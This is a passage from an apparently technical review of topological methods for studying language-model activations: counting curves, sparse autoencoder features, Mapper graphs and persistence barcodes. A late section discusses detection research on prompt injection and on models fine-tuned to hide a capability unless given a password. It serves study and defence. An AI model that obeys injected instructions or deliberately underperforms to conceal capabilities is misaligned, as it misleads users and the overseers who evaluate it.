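With a gap of 30°, the open arc has the same H1 bar as twelve points spaced evenly around a whole circle. A null model would not reveal that the arc is open, because random data rarely produce such a bar and the arc would pass the test. Labels would help, since the lowest and highest values would be next to each other on the supposed loop.

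This could easily happen with character counts. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a counting curve at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Three principal components explained 96.8 per cent of the variance among the averages for counts 1 to 150. In the first two components, the curve takes about 155 characters to complete a turn, which leaves a gap of only 13° between 1 and 150. If the curve lay on a perfect circle, the loop's ratio of death to birth would be 7.4. The third component rises with the count and separates the ends. In the idealised helix that Todd and colleagues use, the rise is about equal to the radius, so the loop would be born at 0.99 and die at 1.80, a ratio of 1.8. Keeping two components instead of three would therefore make a weak loop look strong.

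### Counting curves in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports a wider search, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged, the layer where a linear probe best predicted the count, and how much of the variance at that layer three components explained.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
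|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. Even when a probe can read the character count from a model, the model may not predict line breaks well. The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but the larger one predicted nearly twice as many breaks.

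These curves differ from Haiku's in two ways. The best layer was never one of the first two, and three components explained about as much variance as six did in Haiku. Part of the difference may come from the data. Every line in T-Tech's documents had the same maximum width, whereas Gurnee and colleagues varied it. With a fixed width, the count also determines the number of characters remaining, so a probe could have used either. The length of a turn may be an artifact of the analysis. It was 154 to 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, close to the 150 characters analyzed, and PCA often produces waves that fit the range of the data. Repeating the analysis with counts from 1 to 100 would show whether the length depends on that range.

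T-Tech's evidence is correlational, but Todd and colleagues intervened. Removing the three main components in Llama greatly increased its line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They also trained a small set of added weights to pull the average activation for each count towards an ideal helix, without training on the model's predictions. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

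When Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaner helix into the original model, the counting error barely changed, from 13.5 to 12.9, so training towards the helix must have improved something else as well. Their experiments on month questions provide better evidence that shape matters. Training towards ideal decimal rings, of the kind Feucht and colleagues had found, raised accuracy from 36 to 73 per cent, whereas using the model's own uneven averages as targets in the same planes raised it only to 62 per cent.

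Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B for similar curves for bracket depth, code indentation, table position and number size. The results were mixed. A single component explained over 90 per cent of the variance among the averages for bracket depth, but in one Gemma model that component mostly separated depth 0 from the rest, and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. Number size needed four or five components and showed no clear order.

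Bassi and Tomar also scored how much each attention head "twists" a curve. On indentation, Qwen's heads scored far higher than Gemma's and kept the levels in order. However, the score measures changes in the distances between averages, which a pure rotation leaves unchanged, so it could miss the operation that matters most in Haiku. They tested whether their subspaces affect a probe's accuracy, but left open whether the models use them.

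### How dictionaries divide a manifold

Haiku's ten features divide the counting curve quite neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders usually do this. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, one for each concept present. An autoencoder *captures* a manifold that lies in k dimensions if a fixed set of at most k directions can reconstruct every point on it to within a chosen error. The same directions stay active along the whole manifold, and only their strengths change.

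The alternative is tiling, which takes two forms. In *shattering*, many directions each cover their own stretch of the manifold and rarely overlap. In *dilution*, many directions are active in overlapping groups, and no small set of them is enough to describe the manifold.

The definition of capture is slightly too strict, because a sparse autoencoder can only add directions with positive weights. Two such directions reach less than half of a circle centred on the origin, so at least three are needed to capture the whole circle, even though k is 2. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions, but their proof uses an idealised decoder that allows negative weights.

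They first tested the idea on 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, placed in random directions of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained autoencoders with 512 directions and varied how many could be active at once. By their reconstruction score, capture was best with about 4 active directions and got worse with fewer or more. This is puzzling because capturing four of these shapes at once should take about ten directions on average. A separate analysis of which directions were active together grouped them by shape most clearly at 8 to 16 active directions, which fits the definition better.

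In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19, with dictionaries of about 33,000 or 65,000 directions. None captured the tested manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they added directions well beyond the manifold's own number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. On the curve of years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

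Because a manifold's directions are scattered through the dictionary, researchers need a way to regroup them. Engels and colleagues had grouped directions that point in similar ways, but this failed to recover the groups in a test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Statistics on which features are active together worked better, especially an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair is linked after accounting for all the others. That test used only nine features, but the same method applied to a whole dictionary recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found a previously unknown manifold for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

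Topology applies more directly to dictionaries that store points instead of directions and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of those points. If the points cover a manifold closely enough, their Vietoris–Rips complex at a suitable threshold has the manifold's topology. But Bhalla and colleagues show that this fails when activations combine several concepts. Each stored point then represents a combination, such as a particular weekday with a particular temperature, so the complex has the topology of the combined shape, not of the ring of weekdays.

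### What one direction can mean

Researchers often label dictionary features one at a time by looking at the text that activates them. "Between 35 and 55 characters into the line" would be an accurate label for one of Haiku's features, but it omits that the feature and its neighbours together represent an exact count. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of count features in open models often missed even their connection to position. Gurnee and colleagues themselves couldn't tell what many of the features represented until they plotted the features' activity against known counts.

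How the features divide up a manifold can also depend on the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues found that different autoencoders learned noticeably different directions, although their combined activity gave very similar coordinates along each manifold. A researcher who finds ten features in one dictionary and twenty in another may therefore be looking at the same variable. Haiku's count features were more stable and covered similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, but those dictionaries were all made with the same method.

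A single direction may still be enough to describe some features, such as a property that is either present or absent. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts they expected to vary continuously, so their results don't show how common such concepts are.

Steering with one direction can give misleading results for a continuous property. Suppose an activation lies at 60° on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher tries to move it to 0° by adding a vector of length 1 in that direction. The activation moves only to 30°, and its distance from the centre grows to 1.73. Adding more brings the angle closer to 0° but takes the activation further from the circle. If the model's behaviour changes unexpectedly, the cause may be the new angle or the unusual distance from the centre. Replacing one average activation with another, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the character count, avoids this problem because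 it moves the activation from one point on the curve to another.

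## Unlabelled clouds of tokens and features

Gurnee and colleagues recognised Haiku's counting curve because they could calculate the character count at every token. Researchers without such a variable in mind can't check a curve or loop against labels. They can still test a general assumption about a point cloud, such as smoothness, or turn it into a map for a person to interpret.

### Do token embeddings lie on a smooth surface?

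A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears. Many methods treat these embeddings as samples from a manifold, a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this assumption at every token in the vocabularies of four open models.

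Their test counts neighbours. On a flat, evenly sampled surface with d dimensions, the number of points N(r) within a distance r of a given point is proportional to rᵈ, so

log N(r) = d log r + constant.

The slope of this line is the local dimension. Under the null hypothesis, the surface around the token is smooth and doesn't bend too sharply, so the slope stays the same as r grows. The researchers estimated how much bending to allow by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. A significant change in slope may therefore indicate a corner, a junction, or just a sharper bend than they allowed for.

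They also tested a weaker assumption, that the embeddings form a fibre bundle. A long, narrow strip is a simple example. A small disc inside the strip grows in area as r², but once it is wider than the strip, the area it covers grows only as r. The slope falls from 2 to 1, which a fibre bundle permits. It doesn't permit a rise, such as the one around a point on a thin thread attached to a solid lump. (Uneven sampling could also cause a rise, if a token in a sparse part of a flat sheet has a dense patch nearby.)

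The threshold was p < 0.001, so about one regular token in a thousand would fail by chance if each token were tested once without correction.

| Model | Tokens | Failed manifold test | Expected by chance | Failed fibre-bundle tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 |

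Robinson and colleagues describe their p-values as accounting for multiple testing. If the correction covers every token in a vocabulary, all the failures are meaningful, but otherwise chance could explain most of them. Even then, at least one token in each model would remain significant after a strict correction. In GPT-2, two would: "Xan" and "chemist", both with p-values below 10⁻⁷.

A single irregular point is enough to rule out a manifold, so a handful of tokens could be enough to support the paper's conclusion. But those tokens are weak evidence about the other 99.9 per cent, and passing the test is not evidence of smoothness.

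The researchers also point out that the estimated dimension varies widely, whereas a connected manifold has only one. In GPT-2, a quarter of the estimates at small radii are 20 or lower and a quarter are 531 or higher. But 50,000 points are far too few to measure such high dimensions. At a slope of 389, GPT-2's median, the number of tokens within the radius would grow from one to the entire vocabulary while the radius grew by less than 3 per cent. Slopes this steep mean that the distances are nearly equal, as they would also be for noise in hundreds of dimensions.

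### What a failure would affect

Irregular points matter most for methods that measure distances along a surface or move between tokens on it. Near a junction or sharp point, a small change of position can greatly alter the shortest route. UMAP, a common method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, does not reveal these points, because it fits a smooth surface whether or not the data have one.

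Persistent homology doesn't need a smooth surface. A circle with a corner or a tail still has one loop, and the stability theorem covers any finite cloud. Smoothness matters when researchers infer a specific shape from Betti numbers. Benas and colleagues could identify a torus partly because they had checked that their cloud was a surface without edges or junctions.

The result also doesn't contradict the calendar rings and counting curves, which come from selected activations in later layers. Robinson and colleagues analysed whole vocabularies before the first layer. A vocabulary could contain smooth curves for months and years as well as junctions at words with several meanings. They suggest that such words cause some of the irregularities, and the tokens that failed include "affect", "wins" and "monitor". To support this, they would need to compare how common such words are among the tokens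 that failed and the tokens that passed.

They also predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable answers. They prove that, under certain conditions, a typical transformer carries irregularities in its token embeddings through to its output. One condition is that the output has more than 2wd/ℓ tokens, where w is the length of the context, d the dimension of a smooth surface containing the embeddings, and ℓ the number of coordinates. With the small-radius estimates of d, Mistral needs 97 tokens of output and Pythia 217, while GPT-2 and Llemma would need more than their contexts can hold. Rewording prompts would be an easy way to test the prediction, but the researchers left this to future work.

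### How Mapper draws a graph

Mapper is a method for exploring a cloud rather than testing an assumption about it. It turns the cloud into a graph in four steps:

1. **Choose a lens.** This is a function that gives each point one number, such as its height or its distance from the origin.
2. **Divide the lens's range into overlapping intervals.** Points in an overlap belong to both intervals.
3. **Cluster the points in each interval.** Clustering uses distances in the original space, so points with the same lens value can fall into different clusters.
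4. **Draw the graph.** Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins any two clusters that share a point.

The earlier example has twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with one point at the top. Here the lens is height, and two points are in the same cluster if a chain of points connects them in steps of at most 0.6 each. Neighbours are 0.518 apart, so each step can only join neighbours.

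With three intervals, from −1 to −0.4, −0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 1, the bottom and top intervals each contain one cluster of five points. The middle interval contains two clusters of three points, one on the left and one on the right. Each of these two clusters shares one point with the bottom cluster and one with the top cluster, so the graph is a loop of four nodes. Other choices give different graphs for the same points.

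| Intervals of height | Longest step | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.4, −0.6 to 0.6, 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 | Four nodes in a loop |
| −1 to 0.1, −0.1 to 1 | 0.6 | Two nodes joined by an edge |
| −1 to −0.3, −0.4 to 0.4, 0.3 to 1 | 0.6 | Four separate nodes |
| −1 to −0.4, −0.6 to 0.6, 0.4 to 1 | 1.8 | Three nodes in a row |

In the second row, the top and bottom halves meet on both sides of the circle, but the graph shows this as a single edge. In the third row, the intervals overlap but no point lies in the overlaps. In the last row, the longer step merges the left and right clusters.

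Mapper can also produce a loop that the data don't have. If a solid disc has a sparse patch in the middle, the points in the middle interval could split into two clusters and give the same four-node loop. Persistent homology avoids some of these false loops by following a loop across all thresholds, whereas a Mapper graph shows the result for one combination of settings.

Ball mapper, a variant that needs no lens, covers the cloud with balls of a fixed radius, makes each ball a node and joins balls that share points. On the twelve-point circle, balls of radius 0.6 can give a ring of six nodes, while two balls of radius 1.8 can cover all the points and give a single edge. The method has fewer settings to choose, but the radius still determines whether the loop appears.

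### Maps of words in context

Early tools that applied Mapper to language models relied on people to interpret the graphs. *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. TopoAct showed a branch of water-related words that shifted from the sea to cooking, with words such as "oil" in a pan. TopoBERT, applied to a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, showed a path from words used at the start of a sentence to the same words used later in it. Experts had to find such patterns by reading the sentences behind each node, which is slow when a graph covers thousands of words.

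Explainable Mapper gives this reading to a language model. An explanation agent receives the words and sentences in a node, path or connected piece of the graph and describes what they have in common. A verification agent then checks whether the description is stable:

1. It changes one word in each sentence, leaving the word under study alone.
2. It keeps changed sentences in which that word's activation stays close to the original node.
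3. It writes a new description from the changed sentences, using the same instructions.
4. It scores the similarity of the two descriptions.

In one example, Yan and colleagues followed the word "since" through a BERT model trained to label the meanings of prepositions. In layer 1, its temporal and causal uses were mixed. In layer 6 they lay along a path from one meaning to the other, and in layer 12 they were in separate pieces. The description of the path had a stability score of 0.8. The separation is unsurprising because the model was trained to tell these meanings apart. The researchers had labels for both meanings, so a probe at each layer could have measured the change directly.

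A second analysis used 27,504 words from the CIA World Factbook and models without this extra training. In the last layer of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, "government" split into one group about public finances and another about reform and politics. Another group contained the names of the five oceans. These groups are better examples of exploration because nobody had specified them in advance. But they are fairly easy to recognise from the words alone, and ordinary clustering might also have found them.

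Yan and colleagues stress that a description can be stable without being correct. The second step of the check also makes a high score more likely by discarding sentences that move the word away from the node. A vague description can score well too, since "words about the economy" would fit almost any sentence in an economic report. The score has no baseline, such as the result for random groups of the same number of words. A stricter check would give the description to someone who hasn't seen the graph and ask them which new sentences belong in the node.

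Descriptions of paths need a control even more. Any two nodes in a connected piece of a graph have a path between them, and a language model prompted to describe how meaning changes along that path will probably produce a description. Descriptions of random paths would show how often it does so for arbitrary paths.

Six researchers, none of whom had used Mapper before, tried the tool in 90-minute sessions. They found it faster than reading every sentence, but some thought its descriptions were generic. In about half of the 26 cases that Yan and colleagues analysed, the researcher had no hypothesis before asking the agent. One researcher couldn't interpret a node containing words such as "continue", "remain" and "account". The agent suggested verbs for ongoing states in an economic context, and the researcher accepted this after rereading the same sentences that the agent had based its suggestion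 on.

The tool leaves out loops because earlier work had found that small cycles in Mapper graphs can be artefacts. Its default lens, the length of each activation, could also hide a real ring. All twelve points on the example circle are the same distance from the centre, so they would fall into the same interval and form a single node. The tool is therefore useful for finding groups and gradual transitions, but not calendar rings. It also hasn't been adapted to models that generate text, such as Llama and GPT.

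Researchers can check the graph numerically when they have something outside it to compare it with. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) applied Mapper to a model trained to detect offensive language. The connected pieces of the graph closely matched the model's own predictions, even for texts on which human annotators disagreed. This confirms that the graph reflects the model's classes, but the researchers already knew those classes.

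### Maps of sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders produce tens of thousands of features in no particular order. The forum post *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using Mapper to arrange them. In one of its examples, the weights of neurons in the first two layers of VGG16, an image-recognition network, formed circular graphs. The neurons around the circle detected gradual changes from light to dark in different directions. Direction is a circular variable, so the unlabelled graphs had a natural interpretation.

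Applying the method directly to a language model's weights or activations revealed less, so the post's authors used autoencoder features from GPT-2 small and compared them by how similarly they were active across a body of text. They highlight three neighbouring groups:

- "regard to", "attributed to", "associated with", "likening to"
- "connect", "link", "belong", "contribute", "refer"
- "in conjunction with", "listening to", "according to", "access to"

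The post interprets these groups as a progression towards more explicit kinds of relationship. A simpler explanation is grammar, since every phrase in the first and third groups ends in "to" or "with", and the verbs in the second group often come before one of those words. The post includes no test to distinguish the two explanations, and no intervention to show whether the model uses the groups.

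Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, start with named concepts instead. They took about 65,000 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and kept those whose automatically generated descriptions resembled an entry in a list of concepts, such as a list of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories. They then used ball mapper to arrange the selected features by direction.

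Features for food and electronic devices were mixed in the first layer and more clearly separated in the last. One node, on the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees. The descriptions determined which features appeared but not their positions, so the arrangements provide some information about the model's geometry. However, the researchers did not compare them with random selections of features. A concept missing from the list could also appear only if its description resembled another entry. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the automatic descriptions. For example, a search for "fox" found features about Fox News, with "wolf" as their nearest neighbour.

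### From a map to a discovery

Most of these graphs organise feature directions that a sparse autoencoder had already found, with descriptions written by a language model or a person. Mapper shows which features are close together, which can help someone decide what to examine next. None of the studies shows that the model uses a group or path from the graph in its computation.

The best argument for exploration is that a probe can test only variables someone has thought of. A co-author of the forum post later shared code for building similar graphs from the features' directions, and reported in the comments that, unexpectedly, a large group of GPT-2 features appeared to respond to the previous token but most of their automatic descriptions were wrong. A researcher who trusted those descriptions would have had no reason to train a probe for the previous token. Seeing the features together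 made the shared error easier to notice.

Researchers can test a hypothesis from a map on data not used to draw it. For the previous-token features, they could hold the current token fixed, vary the one before it and measure whether the features respond as expected. The author suggested that a single attention head might compute the features or take them as input, but had not checked. If a head computes them, disabling it should stop them from activating. If the head takes them as input, removing them should change its output. If neither happens, the features may only point in similar directions.

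## Barcodes of normal and adversarial activations

Researchers can also use barcodes to compare point clouds without identifying any loop or group in them. They reduce each barcode to a list of numbers and check whether the numbers differ between two conditions. Fay and colleagues did this on a large scale to test whether attacks on language models consistently change the shape of the activations.

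### Two conditions and 41 statistics

The first condition is prompt injection, in which someone hides an extra instruction in a document that the model receives with a user's request. Fay and colleagues compared these "poisoned" inputs with "clean" ones in six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For the second condition, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to hide a capability by answering certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. They compared activations for the same questions with and without the password.

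At each of five layers, they took the last token's activation for every input and drew 64 random subsamples of 4,096 activations from each class. Each subsample gave one barcode for H0 and H1, which took about 37 seconds on a graphics processor. They summarised each barcode with 41 statistics:

- **35 describe distributions.** These are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles of H0 deaths, H1 births, H1 deaths, H1 lengths, and the ratio of birth to death in H1.
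- **Six describe whole barcodes.** These are the number of bars, their total length and their persistent entropy, for H0 and H1 separately.

Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total length is divided among the bars. If bar i has a share pᵢ of the total, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It equals ln n for n bars of equal length and approaches 0 when one bar makes up nearly all of the total.

Many of these statistics rise and fall together, so the researchers dropped any that correlated too strongly with one they had already kept. This left four to nine statistics per layer for Mistral. For every model, a logistic regression trained on 70 per cent of the subsamples classified all the others correctly.

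### Topological compression

In poisoned clouds, the points were typically further apart and formed fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression" because a few large features replace many small ones. The name can be misleading because the points themselves are more spread out. The table shows where each model followed the pattern.

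| Model | Larger mean H0 death | Fewer loops | Longer loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | yes | yes, but reversed at layer 32 | yes |
| Mistral 7B | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | yes | yes | yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | yes | yes | yes, but reversed at layer 32 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama 3 70B | yes | no consistent direction | yes |

The reversal in Phi-3-mini was large. Poisoned subsamples had 49 to 117 fewer loops than clean ones at layers 8 to 24, but 136 more at layer 32. At layer 1, the mean birth of the loops differed between clean and poisoned subsamples by about 0.001 or less in the three models with published figures, and the direction of the difference varied.

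Results for the second condition were less consistent. The next table gives the mean H1 birth with the password minus the mean without it. If hiding the capability counts as the adversarial state, these values should be negative if the pattern holds.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 8 | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| 16 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| 24 | −0.12 | +0.67 |
| 32 | −0.98 | +14.65 |

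Llama's results matched the prediction at every layer, but Mistral's were the opposite at the last three. The number of loops was more consistent, and was higher with the password at every layer except layer 24 of Mistral, where the two states were almost equal. These results support the claim that the two states differ, but not that both kinds of attack share a single signature at every layer.

The published differences probably come from an earlier run with smaller subsamples. All the differences in loop counts are multiples of 1/300, whereas averages over 64 subsamples would differ by multiples of 1/64. An appendix to the first version of the study, *Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes 300 subsamples of 1,000 activations per class. The second condition had only 3,347 questions, too few for 4,096 different activations in each state.

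### What H0 bars measure

Mean H0 death contributed more than any other statistic to separating the classes in Mistral. In a cloud of n distinct points, every H0 bar starts at zero, and one ends each time the growing threshold joins two separate pieces. Connecting all the points takes n − 1 joins, so there are n − 1 finite bars. Their lengths are the edge lengths of the cloud's minimum spanning tree, the set of connections that links all the points with the smallest total length.

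Take four points in a plane: A at (0,0), B at (1,0), C at (1,2) and D at (5,2).

| Pair | Distance | Effect on H0 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | joins A to B and ends a bar |
| B and C | 2 | joins C to the others and ends a bar |
| A and C | 2.24 | none, because A and C are already connected |
| C and D | 4 | joins D to the others and ends a bar |
| B and D | 4.47 | none |
| A and D | 5.39 | none |

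The finite bars have lengths 1, 2 and 4, with a mean of 2.33. Doubling every coordinate raises the lengths to 2, 4 and 8 and the mean to 4.67, but leaves the shape unchanged. Mean H0 death therefore measures the spacing of the points, so it can separate two classes perfectly even if their clouds have identical topology.

Fay and colleagues point out that mean H0 death represents a block of correlated statistics, including several for H1, because the thresholds at which pieces join are closely related to those at which loops appear. This is true, but it also means the H1 statistics in the block may mostly reflect the spacing between points.

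### Size and shape

A difference in spacing could arise simply because poisoned activations are larger. Fay and colleagues used Euclidean distance and describe no rescaling of the clouds in this analysis. They standardised the barcode statistics before classification, but this only changes the units of each statistic and does not remove differences between the classes.

Of the 41 statistics, 30 double when all distances in the cloud double. The other 11 stay the same. They are the numbers of bars, the entropies and the seven statistics for the ratio of birth to death. The researchers could train a classifier on these 11 alone, using their existing barcodes, to see how much of the separation depends on the cloud's size.

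The lower number of loops can't come from size alone, so it is some evidence of a change in shape. The lower entropy adds less evidence than it appears to, because entropy tends to fall when there are fewer bars.

However, the loops may be longer because the whole cloud is larger. If every distance grows by the same factor, births and lengths grow by that factor too, so the ratio of the increase in mean length to the increase in mean birth should equal the ratio of mean length to mean birth in the original cloud. At layers 16, 24 and 32 of Mistral, the increase in mean length was 2.0 to 2.2 per cent of the increase in mean birth. In a separate experiment at layer 16, the clean cloud's median H1 death was about 3 per cent above its median birth. Uniform enlargement could therefore account for most or all of the extra length.

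The 3 per cent figure also suggests that most of these loops are very weak, because death-to-birth ratios so close to 1 are typical of high-dimensional noise.

That separate experiment used attacks that people designed to evade detection methods, including the one for which the main data set was created. The attacks had fewer loops than the clean examples (4 compared with 12) and a larger median H0 death. But both clouds were small, and the attack cloud had fewer H0 bars (50 compared with 64). A cloud with fewer points tends to have fewer loops. Mean H0 death, the leading statistic in the main analysis, was lower for the attacks (51.7 compared with 55.4). Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attack activations that were very close together, and rely on the median instead. A language model wrote the clean examples, so they may have differed from the attacks in style as well as content.

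### Subsamples and single activations

Each perfect score is for classifying whole subsamples, and pooling thousands of activations makes small differences easy to detect. Suppose the class means of some measurement differ by a tenth of its standard deviation. A threshold halfway between the two means then classifies 52 per cent of single activations correctly. The average of 4,096 independent measurements has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same difference is 6.4 standard deviations and the threshold classifies 99.9 per cent of these averages correctly.

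Fay and colleagues compare their scores with those of linear methods that classify one activation at a time. On Mistral, linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of coordinates that best separates the classes, was 99.5 per cent accurate at layer 1 and 100 per cent accurate at the other four layers. Logistic regression on raw activations scored 87 per cent at layer 1 and at least 99.5 per cent at the others. These results don't show that barcodes are better at separating the classes, because the linear methods had the harder task of classifying single activations. A fair comparison would give a linear method the average of the same 4,096 activations. A detector in a real application also has to judge each input on its own, but this kind of barcode needs a large set of inputs from a single class.

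The subsamples also overlap. If half of the data set's roughly 62,000 examples are clean, each subsample contains about 13 per cent of all the clean activations, and more than 99 per cent of the activations in a test subsample also appear in at least one training subsample. Overlap doesn't explain the results in later layers, because 30 subsamples of 100 activations per class were enough for perfect classification there, and subsamples that small would share few activations. Layer 1 needed at least 500 of the smaller subsamples.

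Fay and colleagues use the classifier mainly to find which statistics differ, and they present barcodes as a complement to linear probes. This is reasonable, but describing the difference still requires separating the effect of an attack from other differences between the inputs.

### Differences between the prompts

The clean and poisoned inputs come from *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), which paired questions and other tasks with passages of text. Each poisoned input has another task inserted at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, usually after a sentence urging the model to follow it. The inserted tasks came from several collections and included coding exercises and harmful requests. A poisoned set therefore contains more text and a wider range of topics than a clean one, and either difference could spread out its activations.

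Because length could be a confounder, they included some longer clean passages in the test set. They also placed every input in a template that ended by asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. The last token was therefore the same in both classes, but its activation prepared the model to list different requests.

In one experiment, Fay and colleagues compared inserted questions with the same questions worded as a natural part of the passage. They trained linear probes on individual inputs to Phi-3-mini and measured the probability that a probe ranks a random poisoned input above a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was only 0.62 and 0.58 at the first and eighth layers, but at least 0.99 at the three later layers they tested. Later layers evidently distinguish an instruction from a mere mention of the same question. In early layers, much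 of the difference between ordinary clean and poisoned inputs may come from their content, which weakens the claim by Fay and colleagues that the effect of an attack emerges early.

The poisoned inputs also had mixed effects on the models. Fay and colleagues measured how evenly the variance among an activation's 30 nearest neighbours was spread across directions. In the middle layers of Llama, the variance was more even than for clean inputs when the model followed or ignored the injected instruction, and less even when it refused. Combining these groups could produce a barcode that does not reflect the shape of any single group. Fay and colleagues chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned inputs, so the effect may be exaggerated.

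A direct control would be to divide the clean inputs by topic or source and train the same classifier to separate the two parts. A perfect score would show that barcodes can separate harmless collections of prompts just as well. Fay and colleagues compared clean inputs with each other using the neighbour measure, but they split the inputs at random and did not report the same test for barcodes.

The second condition has better-matched prompts, because each question appears with and without the password. The change in direction in Mistral is therefore stronger evidence against a shared signature than it would be if the prompts were poorly matched.

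### Comparing models and layers

Barcodes allow comparisons between models with unrelated coordinates. A sparse autoencoder learns directions specific to one model, and researchers can't directly compare them with those of another. Barcodes depend only on distances, so Fay and colleagues could compute the same 41 statistics for all six models. The scale-free statistics are directly comparable if the subsamples have the same number of points, but raw bar lengths are not. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires the same care.

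To examine changes between layers, Fay and colleagues built a different kind of point cloud from each input. They plotted each coordinate of the activation, which they call a neuron, as one point, with its value at one layer on the horizontal axis and its value at another on the vertical axis. A 4,096-dimensional model therefore gave 4,096 points. Most lay near the diagonal, because the residual stream carries much of each coordinate's value to the next layer.

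They computed barcodes for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs and compared the total length of the H1 bars. In Mistral, the total was larger for clean inputs in early layers and larger for poisoned inputs after about layer 12. The same switch happened in Llama 3 8B at around layer 15 or later, but in Phi-3-mini the total for the original activations was always larger for clean inputs.

Fay and colleagues did test the effect of size here, by repeating the analysis after normalising every activation to a mean of zero and a variance of one. In the first version of the study, they reported that normalising reduced the differences and removed the trend across layers, and they took this as evidence of a real change in shape. But a trend that disappears after normalising is probably due to size. The published version omits this argument and reports that differences remain in the normalised activations.

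As a control, Fay and colleagues then randomly reordered the coordinates so that their values at the two layers were no longer correctly paired. The difference between the classes largely disappeared, and they conclude that it depends on specific pathways between neurons. The control does show that the pairing matters, but reordering also removes the overall correlation between layers and turns a narrow band of points into a round cloud. If clean and poisoned activations simply change by different amounts between layers, their bands will differ in width, and the control will remove that difference too. Comparing the result with the ordinary correlation coefficient would show whether the loops add any information.

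Unlike the first analysis, this one depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the residual stream would produce a different set of points in the plane.

Fay and colleagues suggest that the variance of a barcode statistic could identify the most affected layers without labels. For the total length of H1 bars, the rank correlation between a layer's overall variance and the difference between its classes was 0.78 in Mistral, 0.50 in Phi-3-mini and 0.93 in Llama. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a difference between the classes adds to the overall variance. If a fraction p of the inputs is poisoned and the class means differ by δ, the difference adds p(1 − p)δ², which is 0.25δ² when the classes are the same size. If only 1 per cent of inputs are poisoned, as might happen in practice, this contribution is about 25 times smaller, so the method may work much less well.

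Fay and colleagues did not try to interpret any loop. Their results describe differences between point clouds and don't identify a feature manifold or a circuit.

### The tokens of a single question

In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) computed a separate barcode for each question, so they didn't need a large set of inputs. The points are the activations of all the question's tokens at one layer, after PCA. They wanted to detect ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory questions and make models ask for clarification instead of guessing.

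They summarised each barcode with seven statistics. The three for H0 are the mean length, the entropy and the share of the total length in the five longest bars. The four for H1 are the total and maximum lengths divided by the diameter of the cloud, the entropy, and whether there is any loop. They trained a logistic regression on these statistics and chose the layer on separate validation data.

The experiments cover eight models and two data sets. AmbigQA pairs an ambiguous version of each question with a clear one. CLAMBER has nine categories, eight for different problems and one for clear questions. The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over the eight models. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each category and gives every category equal weight.

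| Method | AmbigQA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Seven barcode statistics | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| H0 statistics only | 78.6% | 36.5% |
| H1 statistics only | 66.7% | 25.3% |
| Seven selected neurons | 75.5% | 36.6% |
| Asking the model, with examples | 54.1% | 35.8% |

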